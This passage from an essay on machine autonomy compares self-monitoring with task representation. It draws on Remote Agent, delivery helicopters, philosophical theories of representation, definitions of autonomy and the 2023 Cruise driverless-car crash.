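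The planner and the monitor use the same logic and the same description of the world. "Attached" is an effect of picking up a box and a precondition of releasing it in the planner, and the monitor checks whether that same condition holds. The system can therefore derive some checks from the plan automatically. If picking up the box makes "attached" true, releasing the box requires it, and no action in between changes it, then the system can add a check that the box stays attached for the whole flight. Designers can mark which conditions need monitoring, since some failures don't matter and some facts take a lot of resources to measure.

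The monitor can also take into account which action is in progress. A box coming off the magnet is a failure in mid-flight but a successful delivery at the destination. The magnet may behave identically in both cases, so a check on the magnet alone couldn't distinguish them. Another formula triggers an alarm only if the engine slows during a climb and the climb then ends short of the required altitude. An ordinary limit check would raise an alarm whenever the engine slowed, even if the helicopter reached its altitude without difficulty.

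When a formula fails, the system runs a recovery procedure, collects new information and plans again. The procedure may also correct an assumption. For instance, if a helicopter can't take off with a loaded carrier, the system revises its estimate of how many boxes the helicopter can lift at once.

The evidence for this comes partly from real flights, but Kvarnström and colleagues tested deliveries in simulation because the winch and magnet were still under development. The simulation ran the helicopters' own flight control software and modelled how dropped boxes could bounce and roll away. The system detected various kinds of failure, though the paper gives no rate for missed failures or false alarms. The checks took little computing power. With a reading every tenth of a second, 5 per cent of the onboard processor could handle 125 copies of one test formula even in the worst case.

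Every check on the world still depends on a sensor. If the software inferred "attached" only from the current in the magnet, the formula would refer to the box, but the system would be testing only the magnet. To check the box, the system needs evidence that depends on the box, such as its weight on the winch or a camera image.

A system can also represent what its own parts are for. Hernández, Bermejo-Alonso and Sanz (2018), in *A self-adaptation framework based on functional knowledge for augmented autonomy in robots*, point out that the knowledge linking a robot's design to its mission usually stays "only in the mind of engineers". Their framework stores some of it in the robot, in a model that lists functions, such as working out where the robot is, and the combinations of components that can provide each function. When a sensor fails, an extra control layer looks for another combination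 that provides the same function.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a planning program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technologies. Remote Agent received goals instead of a list of timed commands. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues report in *Remote Agent Experiment* (2000) that it was given only two goals, which were to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

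Neither goal says how to achieve it. For the first one, Remote Agent worked out the details as follows:

1. According to the planner's model of the spacecraft, determining the orbit requires pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner obtained a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software.
2. A picture requires the camera to point at the asteroid. If the probe faced the wrong way, the planner added a turn.
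3. A second component, the executive, divided each task in the plan into individual commands. While the camera took pictures, the executive checked that it stayed on.
4. A third component, Livingstone, compared the commands and the sensor readings with models of the hardware and inferred what state each device was in.

The experiment began on Monday 17 May. The planner's search went differently than it had in a rehearsal the day before, which worried the engineers. They then found that the probe's file of asteroid goals differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. Next, the engineers tested the system by simulating a camera switch that was stuck on. The plan required the camera to be off, so Remote Agent made a new plan that left it on.

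The ion engine then started on schedule, but by about seven on Tuesday morning it was clear that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop it. Telemetry (the data a spacecraft sends home) showed that the plan was stuck but Remote Agent was otherwise healthy. According to a later edition of the report, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, the telemetry included heartbeats from Remote Agent's components. The engineers stopped the experiment, having met about 70 per cent of its objectives.

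The fault was in the executive, where two processes were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. This happened only if they reached a certain point in the wrong order, and it had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. Remote Agent had a goal, a plan and a model of the engine, but it could not stop the engine while the executive, which sent the commands, was stuck. A simple timer on the executive's progress might have caught the problem sooner. A system that represents its task therefore still needs the self-monitoring described in the previous section.

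Accounts differ on how much the program helped to find the fault. JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) says the program provided "all the clues" and a list of possible causes. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) says the engineers used the program's low-level commands to collect information, and that the cause was a gap in the code. The second account gives the program less credit and is probably more reliable, since the engineers wrote it for other engineers.

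The mission's managers declined to install the corrected code because it had not had enough testing. The team designed and tested a new six-hour experiment overnight and ran it on Friday. Remote Agent dealt with three more simulated faults by resetting an electronics unit, recognising that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, and switching to other thrusters when one appeared to be stuck shut. An unplanned fault also occurred when a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before reaching Remote Agent, whose record of the engine then no longer matched its real state. The mismatch was harmless, and the team met all its remaining objectives.

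By then, Remote Agent had controlled the probe for 35 hours in total. This showed that a planner could operate a spacecraft, but the test included only four simulated faults, all chosen by the team, so it provides little evidence of how reliably a planner would do so over a long mission.

Bernard, Dorais and colleagues describe ordinary software as following instructions "with no knowledge of what the intended result was". They say Remote Agent works from goals and models instead. But in a passage on risk, they write that its behaviour is not qualitatively different from that of conventional fault protection, because both act on the spacecraft's current state rather than on direct commands. The two statements are compatible if the first is about how the software arrives at its commands and the second about how it behaves from the outside. It is harder to decide whether a model inside a computer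 counts as knowledge of a result, and philosophers have worked on a more general version of that problem.

### When an internal state is about something

Many states inside a machine correlate with its task without representing it. As the delivery robot drives to room 4, its battery runs down, so the battery reading correlates with the distance it has travelled. But if the robot uses the reading only to decide when to recharge, the reading represents the charge, not the distance.

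Fred Dretske started from correlation and added conditions. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he defined what it takes for a signal to carry information. A signal *r* carries the information that something is the case, *F*, if

P(*F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*F* | *k*) < 1

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. In words, the signal makes *F* certain, and *F* wasn't certain without it. It follows that information can't be false. If a fuel gauge is stuck at "full", its needle carries no information about the tank at all.

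Yet we want to say that the stuck gauge is wrong. Dretske's solution, developed in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), relies on functions. The gauge represents the fuel level because its function is to indicate the fuel level, and it misrepresents the level when it fails to do so. He argued that an internal state in an animal can acquire such a function through learning, when it comes to control a movement because of what it indicates.

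Ruth Millikan also relies on functions but begins with whatever uses the state. In her view, a state represents the condition that must hold for the user to do its job in the normal way. The state need not correlate reliably with that condition. A beaver slaps its tail on the water to signal danger, and other beavers dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, a slap still means danger, because diving helps the beavers only when danger is present.

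The two approaches can give different answers. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them down, away from oxygen-rich water, which harms them. If a researcher holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up into that water and die. On one reading of Dretske's account, the magnets still correctly indicate the direction of the magnetic field around them. On Millikan's account, they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, because that is what the bacteria need, and so in this case they misrepresent it.

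Together, the two accounts suggest four conditions for a representation. It carries information about something (at least in normal circumstances), it has the function of carrying that information, it guides action, and it can be mistaken. Millikan would not require the first. The table applies the four conditions to three examples.

| | Temperature sensor in a thermostat | Drug concentration stored in a pump | A planner's goal, "the parcel is in room 4" |
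|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Yes, about the air around it | Only if it matches the syringe that staff load | Not about where the parcel is now |
| Has a function | Yes, given by its designers | Yes, given by designers and the hospital | Yes, given by designers and the user |
| Guides action | Switches the heating | Determines how much fluid the pump delivers | Determines the plan |
| Can be mistaken | Yes, if a lamp warms the sensor | Yes, as in the three fentanyl overdoses | Only if it differs from what the user wanted |

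The thermostat meets every condition, so its sensor represents the temperature. But the thermostat has no state that stands for whether anyone is at home or feels cold, so it represents little about its task other than the temperature.

By the same reasoning, the motor-speed reading in version B of the infusion pump is also a representation. It carries information about the motor, has the function of doing so, can stop the pump, and can be wrong. Self-monitoring and task representation therefore both involve representations, but they differ in what those representations are about. Version B's readings are about the pump, while version C's data are about the drug.

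The planner's goal fits the conditions least well. The parcel isn't in room 4 when the robot sets off, but that doesn't make the goal a false report. Millikan treats goals and commands as a separate kind of representation, whose function is to bring about the condition they describe. A command can't be true or false, but the robot can fail to fulfil it. The command can also be the wrong one, if the sender meant room 5. The thermostat's setting of 20 degrees is also this kind of representation.

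### Borrowed meaning

In all three examples, the functions come from people. John Searle considered this a fundamental limit. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also handles symbols only by their form. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

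The delivery planner illustrates his point. If we replace "parcel" with "g17" and "room 4" with "g32" throughout its data, it will find the same plan, since the original names help only the engineers.

Searle's critics have made several replies, and he answered the main ones in the same article:

- The person doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work without the room, and would still understand nothing. Critics respond that the memorised program might then be a second system in the same head, with an understanding that the person doesn't share.
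- A computer could understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the person in the room as yet more symbols. On this reply, though, the symbols would at least have a causal connection to the things they stand for.
- A program could simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a simulation reproduces the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, much as a simulated storm leaves everyone dry.

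Stevan Harnad took the robot reply further in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more characters. He proposed that a system can escape this circle only if some of its symbols name categories it can pick out with its own senses. It can then combine these symbols to form others. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could understand "zebra" as a horse with stripes before it has seen one.

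Engineers often use "grounded" in a weaker sense than Harnad's. Kvarnström and colleagues describe software that turns raw sensor readings into symbols "grounded in the world", so "attached" becomes false when the readings show that the box is gone. Engineers chose the category and wrote the code that connects the symbol to the box, whereas Harnad wanted systems to learn their categories from experience, as some newer systems do.

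Daniel Dennett replied that human meaning may be borrowed too. He imagined a vending machine built to recognise American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. In the United States, the machine's internal state meant "quarter", and a Panamanian coin would have fooled it. In Panama, the same state means the Panamanian coin, because the owners now use the machine to detect it. Dennett thought that natural selection gave our own states their functions in a similar way, so we differ from the machine only in degree. Searle rejected this because he considered our own understanding the clearest case of meaning that doesn't depend on anyone else's use.

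Engineers don't have to settle this dispute to build a useful machine. A helicopter's symbols can send it back for a dropped box whether or not they have meaning of their own. (Some roboticists deny that autonomy requires representations at all.) But where the meaning comes from does affect which mistakes a machine can detect. In the fentanyl overdoses, only the staff connected the pump's stored concentration to the fluid in the syringe. When that connection failed, the pump had no reading that could contradict its data. By contrast, a sensor can show that the helicopter's "attached" is false.

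### The instruction, the goal behind it and the limits

Even a well-grounded goal may leave out what the user wants. Kvarnström and colleagues specify a goal by requiring boxes to be close enough to given coordinates. The system doesn't represent the purpose of the deliveries, which is to get food, water and medicine to survivors. If the survivors move to higher ground, a helicopter can satisfy every formula by leaving a box at the given coordinates, without helping anyone.

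The same was true of Remote Agent's 12 hours of thrust. Nayak and colleagues explain that mission managers chose the figure to keep the probe on track for an encounter with an asteroid that July. The planner's goal included the figure but not the reason for it, so nothing in the goal would have shown if the best figure had changed.

A system can also represent limits on how it may pursue a goal. Rakow gives the example of a car that has to drive along a motorway from one place to another within a set time, obey the speed limit, keep a safe distance and "by all means avoid severe collisions". The list is in order of priority, which determines what the car gives up when two requirements conflict, for example when it can arrive on time only by following too closely.

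A system may represent any of these without the others. Version C of the infusion pump has an upper limit on the dose but no goal for the patient. Version D adds a goal, a target blood pressure, but not the reason for it, which is to keep enough blood flowing to the patient's organs. If the patient showed signs of poor blood flow despite a normal reading, a doctor would reconsider the target, but the pump would continue to maintain it.

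A machine that acts on the purpose of its instructions can correct people's mistakes, but it can also override choices that weren't mistakes. Suppose a delivery robot is told to take a parcel to room 4, and its records show that the parcel is for a Dr Lee, who has moved to room 6. The robot could take it to room 6, but the sender may have chosen room 4 for a reason, perhaps because a colleague was waiting there to sign for it. A machine that follows only the instruction is easier to predict, but someone else has to notice when the instruction no longer serves its purpose.

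Newer factory systems leave more of the interpretation of a task to the machine. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) defines a task as a unit of work with an objective, which the system interprets and solves while it runs. The system's representation of the factory comes from a digital twin, a software model that engineers keep synchronised with the physical equipment. Xia lists the need for precise digital models as one limitation of the approach, and still expects people to intervene when safety is at stake.

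## Whether self-monitoring is enough for autonomy

A satellite in safe mode can check its temperatures, charge its batteries and restart its computers for years without human help, yet never take the pictures it was launched to take. Writers who think self-monitoring falls short of autonomy usually have a case like this in mind. Some of their opponents define autonomy by results, however a machine achieves them. Others think autonomy begins with self-maintenance, and see taking pictures as a goal that people set for the satellite.

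### Survival and success

Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues, in *Autonomous and Autonomic Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can achieve its goals without human intervention. They call it autonomic if it configures, optimises, heals and protects itself, the four properties on IBM's list. They point out that a system can operate independently without any of the four. The satellite in safe mode suggests that a system can also be autonomic without being autonomous. They want future spacecraft to be both, because one that pursues its goals but can't recover from faults is likely to be lost.

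One of their own systems, LOGOS, shows how far a system can go in maintaining itself without dealing with its mission. LOGOS was a prototype in which ten software agents took over work from satellite controllers. When a satellite reported an anomaly, one agent looked it up in a store of known anomalies and tried the listed fixes. If none worked, another agent paged a human analyst. The first agent then added the analyst's solution to its store, so it needed less help the next time. None of these steps concerned what the satellite should observe.

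One reply is that survival is a goal too. In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) list four functions of any autonomy system: survival, success, working with other agents, and making sense of new situations. If they are right, a satellite in safe mode is achieving a goal without human intervention, which is how Truszkowski and colleagues define autonomy. The distinction between autonomic and autonomous would then be one of goals rather than abilities.

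In most machines, though, survival matters only because it makes other things possible. Baker and colleagues justify it by saying that a system can't achieve its goals once it has stopped operating. NASA's DART probe was an exception because its goal required its destruction. In September 2022, after guiding itself for roughly four hours, it flew into a small asteroid to change the asteroid's orbit. A probe designed to put its own survival first would have turned away and failed. A machine can use temperature and voltage readings to estimate whether it is likely to keep running, but it can't use them to decide whether it should.

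### Monitoring without goals

In April 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a workshop on computers that know about themselves. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri distinguish self-monitoring from explicit self-awareness. A system has self-monitoring if it purposively monitors, evaluates and intervenes in its own internal processes. Operating systems and insects do this, and it requires no general reasoning. A system has explicit self-awareness if it also has a model of itself, including its history, abilities, goals and knowledge, in a form it can reason with. In an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy, a self-aware swimming robot could stop, review how it swam and work out how to swim better next time, which a fish can't do.

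Their best example of a missing goal is KRAKEN, a program that questioned people in order to add to Cyc, a large store of general knowledge. Early versions did not represent their goals, so they couldn't decide whether a particular question was the best one to ask, fit a question to what came before it, or recognise that their questions might be annoying the user. A watchdog timer or a memory check would not have detected these problems, because none of them was a fault in the engineering sense.

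Cycorp, the company behind KRAKEN, responded by having the program keep a formal record of the conversation, including what the user said, how the program interpreted it and what it showed in return. Amir and colleagues describe these as first steps and don't report how much the interviews improved. They were also discussing self-awareness rather than autonomy, and a program can run by itself even if it asks dull questions.

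The same workshop report contains some evidence for the other side. Researchers at the University of Maryland built a monitor called the Meta-Cognitive Loop, which detects when events differ from expectations, classifies the problem, and puts a response in place. They added a minimal version to programs that learn by trial and reward. Such programs usually recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change, and the monitor significantly improved their recovery.

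So a fairly simple monitor can improve how well a system does its task, but this depends on what the monitor measures. Suppose a program has learned that one corner of a maze is worth 10 points, and someone moves the prize. The program predicts 10 points, gets 0, and starts exploring again. Because the reward is a score for the task, a monitor that compares rewards with predictions is checking the task as well as the program, while a monitor of the processor's temperature would not detect that the prize had moved.

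A machine that monitors itself isn't necessarily conscious, though the word "self-aware" can also suggest that it is. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider distinguish two meanings of consciousness. One is global availability, where the whole system can use a piece of information for memory, speech and decisions. The other is self-monitoring, where a system represents its own processing, such as how confident it should be. Either can occur without the other. Typists, for example, slow down after mistakes they haven't consciously noticed. The information behind a car's low-fuel light isn't globally available, because the car doesn't use it to stop at petrol stations on its own map. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider think a machine with both abilities would behave as though it were conscious. Olivia Carter and colleagues replied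 in 2018 that this account leaves out subjective experience, which is what most people want a theory of consciousness to explain. A fault monitor usually lacks global availability, and if Carter and colleagues are right, adding it wouldn't settle whether the machine is conscious.

### Five functions of an autonomous agent

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis gives engineers a more detailed test. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. He divides it into five functions:

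- Perception interprets the data from sensors and picks out what is relevant.
- Reflection builds a model of the environment and keeps it up to date.
- Goal management chooses the goals that suit the present situation.
- Planning works out how to achieve them.
- Self-adaptation adjusts the system's behaviour through learning and reasoning, and can change how it chooses goals and plans.

Sifakis compares a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a football robot and a driverless car. The thermostat has a fixed goal, a fully specified controller and readings that need no interpretation, so he classifies it as automated but not autonomous. The chess robot has to choose between strategies, but its board is fully visible and the rules never change. The football robot must also keep up with moving players. The car has the hardest task because the number of things around it keeps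 changing and traffic rules are difficult to formalise.

Sifakis also argues against treating "self-" properties as signs of autonomy. An ordinary distributed system, in which each part follows fixed rules and the parts exchange unambiguous messages, organises itself if it can switch between several ways of coordinating. It doesn't need perception, goals or plans to do this. He thinks similar arguments apply to the other "self-" properties. The infusion pump with self-checks fits his argument, because it monitors itself by comparing a few numbers with fixed limits.

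Sifakis's test is less strict than it looks, because he says an autonomous agent uses at least one of the five functions, not all of them. One of his examples of autonomy, for agents that don't deal directly with a physical environment, is a video encoder that adapts to a varying load to avoid skipping frames. That is close to what IBM's autonomic managers do for servers. In his design for agents with a body, the agent plans with a model of its internal environment as well as a model of the external one. He therefore has good grounds to exclude a bare limit check, but some self-managing software would pass his test, if only to a low degree.

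### Results without models

Panos Antsaklis, a control engineer, leaves the machinery out of the definition altogether. According to Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, autonomy always depends on two sets, the goals *G* and the uncertainties *U*. A system is autonomous if it can achieve every goal in *G* without outside help, even when it faces everything in *U*. Uncertainties include anything that could get in the way, from gusts of wind to an ageing engine. Without them, engineers could simply program every step in advance. The level of autonomy is

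*L* = *M*(*G*) × *M*(*U*)

where *M* measures the size of each set. A measure of goals should reflect how many there are, how complex and how important. A measure of uncertainties should reflect their number, size and frequency.

As a crude measure, suppose a system's level of autonomy is the number of goals it can achieve multiplied by the number of uncertainties it can handle. A car's cruise control has one goal, holding a set speed, and handles two uncertainties, gentle hills and wind, so its level is 1 × 2 = 2. If engineers add a fault detector that lets it carry on after one of its two speed sensors fails, the level rises to 1 × 3 = 3. If they instead add the goal of keeping a safe distance from the car in front, and it can achieve both goals under the original uncertainties, the level is 2 × 2 = 4. These numbers depend entirely on how we count, and Antsaklis acknowledges that it is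 difficult to compare systems with different goals. But in the example, self-monitoring is only one way to raise the level of autonomy, and Antsaklis likewise lists failure detection among several, along with feedback, learning and planning.

By this definition, even fixed feedback control has a little autonomy. A simple thermostat can both keep a home comfortable and save energy only if people change the setting when they go out or go to bed. With a smart thermostat that has occupancy sensors, people need to change the setting less often, so it has more autonomy for the same goal.

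This definition is better than counting interventions alone, because it also requires the system to achieve its goals. A timed pump that nobody touches doesn't count as autonomous if the infusion never reaches the patient. The drawback is that the answer depends on which goal someone names. The pump with self-checks may be autonomous with respect to turning its motor at the right speed, but not with respect to the patient's blood pressure. Antsaklis accepts that the same system may be autonomous or not, depending on the stated goals and uncertainties. His definition doesn't require the machine to contain the goal in any form, since the person who describes the machine can supply it.

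Whether a machine can achieve much without a model of its task is partly an empirical question, which Rodney Brooks tried to answer by building robots. In the 1980s most mobile robots used their sensors to build a central model of the room, made a plan and then moved. These robots were slow, and their models were often out of date by the time they were finished. Brooks and his students at MIT instead built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and higher layers could override lower ones. Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that the world is its own best model, as long as the robot senses it often enough.

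His student Jonathan Connell built a robot called Herbert that collected empty drinks cans from offices. One module found a can and drove the robot until the can was in front of it. That module sent no message to the arm. The arm's own module monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. No part of Herbert stored a statement that its job was to collect cans.

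Herbert is good evidence that a useful robot can work without a central model or a written goal, but weaker evidence that it can work without representation. The signal from the beam had the function of indicating an object between the fingers, it guided the hand, and it could be wrong, so it counts as a representation under the conditions set out in the previous section. Brooks disagreed, denying that the numbers passing between his modules stood for anything.

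Herbert's method also has a limited range. In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argue that some tasks require representation because they concern things that are absent, or that have no simple physical property in common. Responding to what it detects is enough for a robot to reach for a can, but not to save one for a colleague who is coming tomorrow, because nothing in front of the robot today indicates the colleague.

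This does little to support the case for self-monitoring. Most of Herbert's sensors faced outwards, and if it had monitored only its own motors and battery, it would have collected no cans. The one exception was the wheel reading, which measured the robot itself, but the arm used it as a sign that a can was waiting. This worked because the robot normally stopped when it had reached a can. If the wheels had stuck against a chair leg, the arm would presumably have reached for a can that wasn't there.

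### Living things and borrowed goals

Everyone so far has taken the system's goals for granted. Biologists and philosophers in the tradition of Francisco Varela think this leaves out the most important part of autonomy. They start with the living cell, whose membrane holds together the chemicals that react inside it. Those reactions in turn produce the membrane's materials. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela treated this kind of circular dependence as the defining feature of an autonomous system. He contrasted autonomy with control, in which a system is governed from outside.

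Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio make the idea more precise in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). They call a structure a constraint if it channels a process without being used up by it, as blood vessels channel blood. An organism has a closed set of constraints, in which each one depends on others for its upkeep and helps to maintain others. The vessels carry blood to the cells, and cells repair the vessels. On this account, a part's function is what it contributes to the organisation that keeps the part in existence, so a part can have a function without a designer or a user.

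Finding sugar matters to a bacterium because it will fall apart without it. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the failure matters only to the sender and the recipient. In this tradition, getting to room 4 is therefore somebody else's goal, however well the robot plans its route. *Autonomy: A Review and a Reappraisal* (Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo, 2007) accordingly distinguishes behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system copes with its surroundings, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it produces and maintains itself. A planetary rover can have a lot of behavioural autonomy and no constitutive autonomy.

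Self-monitoring is part of this account. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone isn't enough, since a system could keep producing itself until the moment it breaks down. An organism must also detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. This sounds much like a limit check with an automatic response, but a comparison with some other systems shows what fault monitoring lacks.

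| | Helps to maintain the conditions it depends on | Monitors its own condition | What sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes, its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns | No | Its own chemistry |
| Bacterium | Yes, it builds and repairs its own parts | Yes | Its own chemistry |
| Infusion pump with self-checks | Hardly, it only stops or sounds an alarm | Yes | Its designers |
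| Servers with an autonomic manager | Partly, they restore software but can't make hardware | Yes | Their administrators |

The pump's designers may have set its low-battery alarm at 20 per cent, but they could have chosen 15. If the battery runs flat, the pump remains intact and works again when someone plugs it in, whereas a bacterium that crosses one of its limits stops being a bacterium. Fault monitoring is therefore not self-maintenance in Varela's sense. The autonomic manager comes closer to self-maintenance, but it protects the servers because administrators want the service they provide.

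Engineers can fairly object that this standard is of little use to them. It puts the timed motor, Remote Agent and a driverless car in the same category, since none of them produces itself. It also isn't obvious that a goal must start inside a system to become its own. Employees spend most of the day on tasks other people gave them, and we usually still consider them autonomous. Froese and his co-authors could answer that an employee takes on the task for reasons of their own, such as paying the rent, and that a robot has no such reasons. That seems right to me as a description of robots, but it doesn't show why engineers should want robots to have them. An infusion pump that put its own continued existence before the patient's would be worse than one that didn't.

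### Judging whether a car can still drive

Self-monitoring is hardest to distinguish from task representation when a machine monitors whether it can still do its job. A driverless car has no driver to notice weak brakes or mud on a camera, so it has to assess its own abilities. This is self-monitoring, but what the car assesses is its ability to perform a task.

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe how a car could monitor itself. The car holds explicit models of itself, including its shape, how it moves, how its parts are connected, and how well it can currently perform each ability it needs. These abilities depend on one another; changing lane, for example, depends on detecting what is behind the car, which depends on particular sensors. If a rear sensor fails, the car can identify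 which manoeuvres are affected instead of just reporting a broken sensor.

The car then limits its choices in two ways:

permitted actions = (actions its surroundings allow) ∩ (actions its own condition allows)

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. Suppose a car could stop, go straight, turn left, turn right or change lane. A lorry blocks the road on the right, which rules out the right turn. The car has lost its rear view, which rules out the lane change. The car can still stop, go straight or turn left.

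Whether a car's remaining abilities are good enough depends on where it is going. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a car can't see behind itself. This makes little difference if it needs to go straight over a crossroads, but would be serious if it needed to change lane to reach its exit. They therefore separate storing information about abilities from judging it. The car can record its remaining field of view without knowing its destination, but it must know the goals of its mission to judge whether that view is sufficient.

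A calculation with invented figures makes the same point. A car's stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the car has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, and about 91 metres from 100. If fog reduces its camera's range to 60 metres, that is plenty for a city street but far too little for a motorway. The 60-metre figure describes the car's present ability but doesn't show whether that ability is adequate.

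Engineers could avoid the problem by fixing a threshold in advance. This works well for a shuttle that runs at one speed on one track. The shuttle compares its sensor range with a stored number and stops if the range is too short. It needs no representation of the journey, because the engineers considered the journey when they chose the number. But any single number will be wrong on some roads for a car that drives on many kinds. A threshold of 100 metres would stop the car in town on a foggy day, while a threshold of 30 metres would let it onto the motorway with too short a sensor range.

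So a machine can measure its abilities without representing its task, and it can apply a judgement that its designers made earlier. But to make that judgement on its own when its tasks vary, it needs some representation of the current task. The representation doesn't need much detail. In this example, the car has to represent its intended speed but not the reason for the trip.

Nolte and colleagues think a driverless car would have to monitor itself even if it had a complete second set of parts, built differently, that let it drive on exactly as before after a failure. Engineers design a driverless car for certain conditions, such as particular roads and weather, and the car would still have to check that it was within them and could respond to what it met there. They also think a car with so many spare parts would be too expensive.

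Some abilities are also difficult to measure. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian at a crossing. The safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that the car fails to detect the pedestrian. The car can't measure this directly, because it would have to detect the pedestrians it had missed. Engineers have to use indirect signs, such as the weather, the time of day, the car's speed and estimates of the detector's own uncertainty.

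One way to estimate that uncertainty is to run several detectors and measure how much they disagree. If three of them detect a pedestrian and two don't, that disagreement is a reason to slow the car down. But if all five miss the same person, they agree, so the estimated uncertainty is low even though they are wrong. According to Schubert and colleagues, the driverless-car companies Zoox and Waymo already monitor the overall health of their vehicles, but don't publish how they choose what to measure.

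### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows how these two kinds of checking can go wrong together. The car belonged to Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) largely owned, and it had nobody at the wheel. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its handling of the crash, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Their reports, which Cruise published together in January 2024, give the following sequence:

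1. At 9.29 in the evening, a woman entered a crosswalk at the junction of Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled.
2. The Cruise car had detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided, but lost track of her about two seconds before it reached her. It began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before impact, and hit her at nearly 19 miles an hour.
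3. The car stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. After a frontal collision like this one it should have stayed where it was, but after a side impact it was programmed to pull over out of traffic.
4. The car set off again with the woman underneath it. It reached almost 8 miles an hour and dragged her about 20 feet.
5. A diagnostic reported that a wheel-speed sensor had failed, and the car shut down. The software would have allowed it to travel up to 100 feet.

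The sensor had probably not failed. According to Quinn Emanuel, the left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, so it turned at a different speed from the other wheels. Firefighters needed heavy rescue tools to free her, and she was seriously injured.

Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site, reports Exponent's findings that most of her body apart from her legs was outside the view of the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that the car failed to locate her. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, a map error also kept the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane. The error wasn't the main cause, but it contributed to the car's needless attempt to reach that lane.

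In step 5, the self-check led to the right action even though its diagnosis was wrong. The diagnostic checked for a broken sensor and could not represent a person under the car. An icy patch under one wheel might have triggered the same shutdown. If the woman had been lying where no wheel touched her, the wheel speeds might have matched and the car could have dragged her up to 80 feet further. In step 3, the car did represent what had happened, but incorrectly. Ariane 5's self-monitoring also reported a failure in working hardware, but that shutdown destroyed the rocket, while the car's shutdown prevented further harm.

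People disagree about how much the car could have done earlier. According to Carrier Management, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who analysed both reports, is more critical. His lessons include the need to recognise and respond to nearby accidents and to build an accurate picture of the scene after a collision. He also questions the assumption that pulling over is a safe default. Both views can be partly right. The car had very little time once the woman was in its lane, but almost three seconds had passed since the Nissan hit her, and the car had no need to hurry after its first stop.

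The evidence needs some caution because Cruise paid for both reports and published Exponent's with parts blacked out. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. This matters most when judging who knew what. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials said that Cruise hadn't told them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew of it before the first briefings, and that staff relied on a video which connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing properly. The firm did not find that staff had set out to mislead anyone. Cruise's chief executive left, and Koopman reports that the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. The account of the wheel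 and the sensor is less open to this kind of doubt because it rests on the car's own data, though outsiders can't check the parts that Cruise withheld.

The crash shows that a monitor can react correctly without identifying the problem. It also shows that representing a task isn't enough to do it safely, since the car represented lanes, vehicles and pedestrians but was wrong about where the woman was and which lane it was in. A single crash can't show how often self-checks prevent harm when a car has misunderstood its situation, or how often they stop one in a dangerous place for no reason. Cruise's own *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) roughly estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

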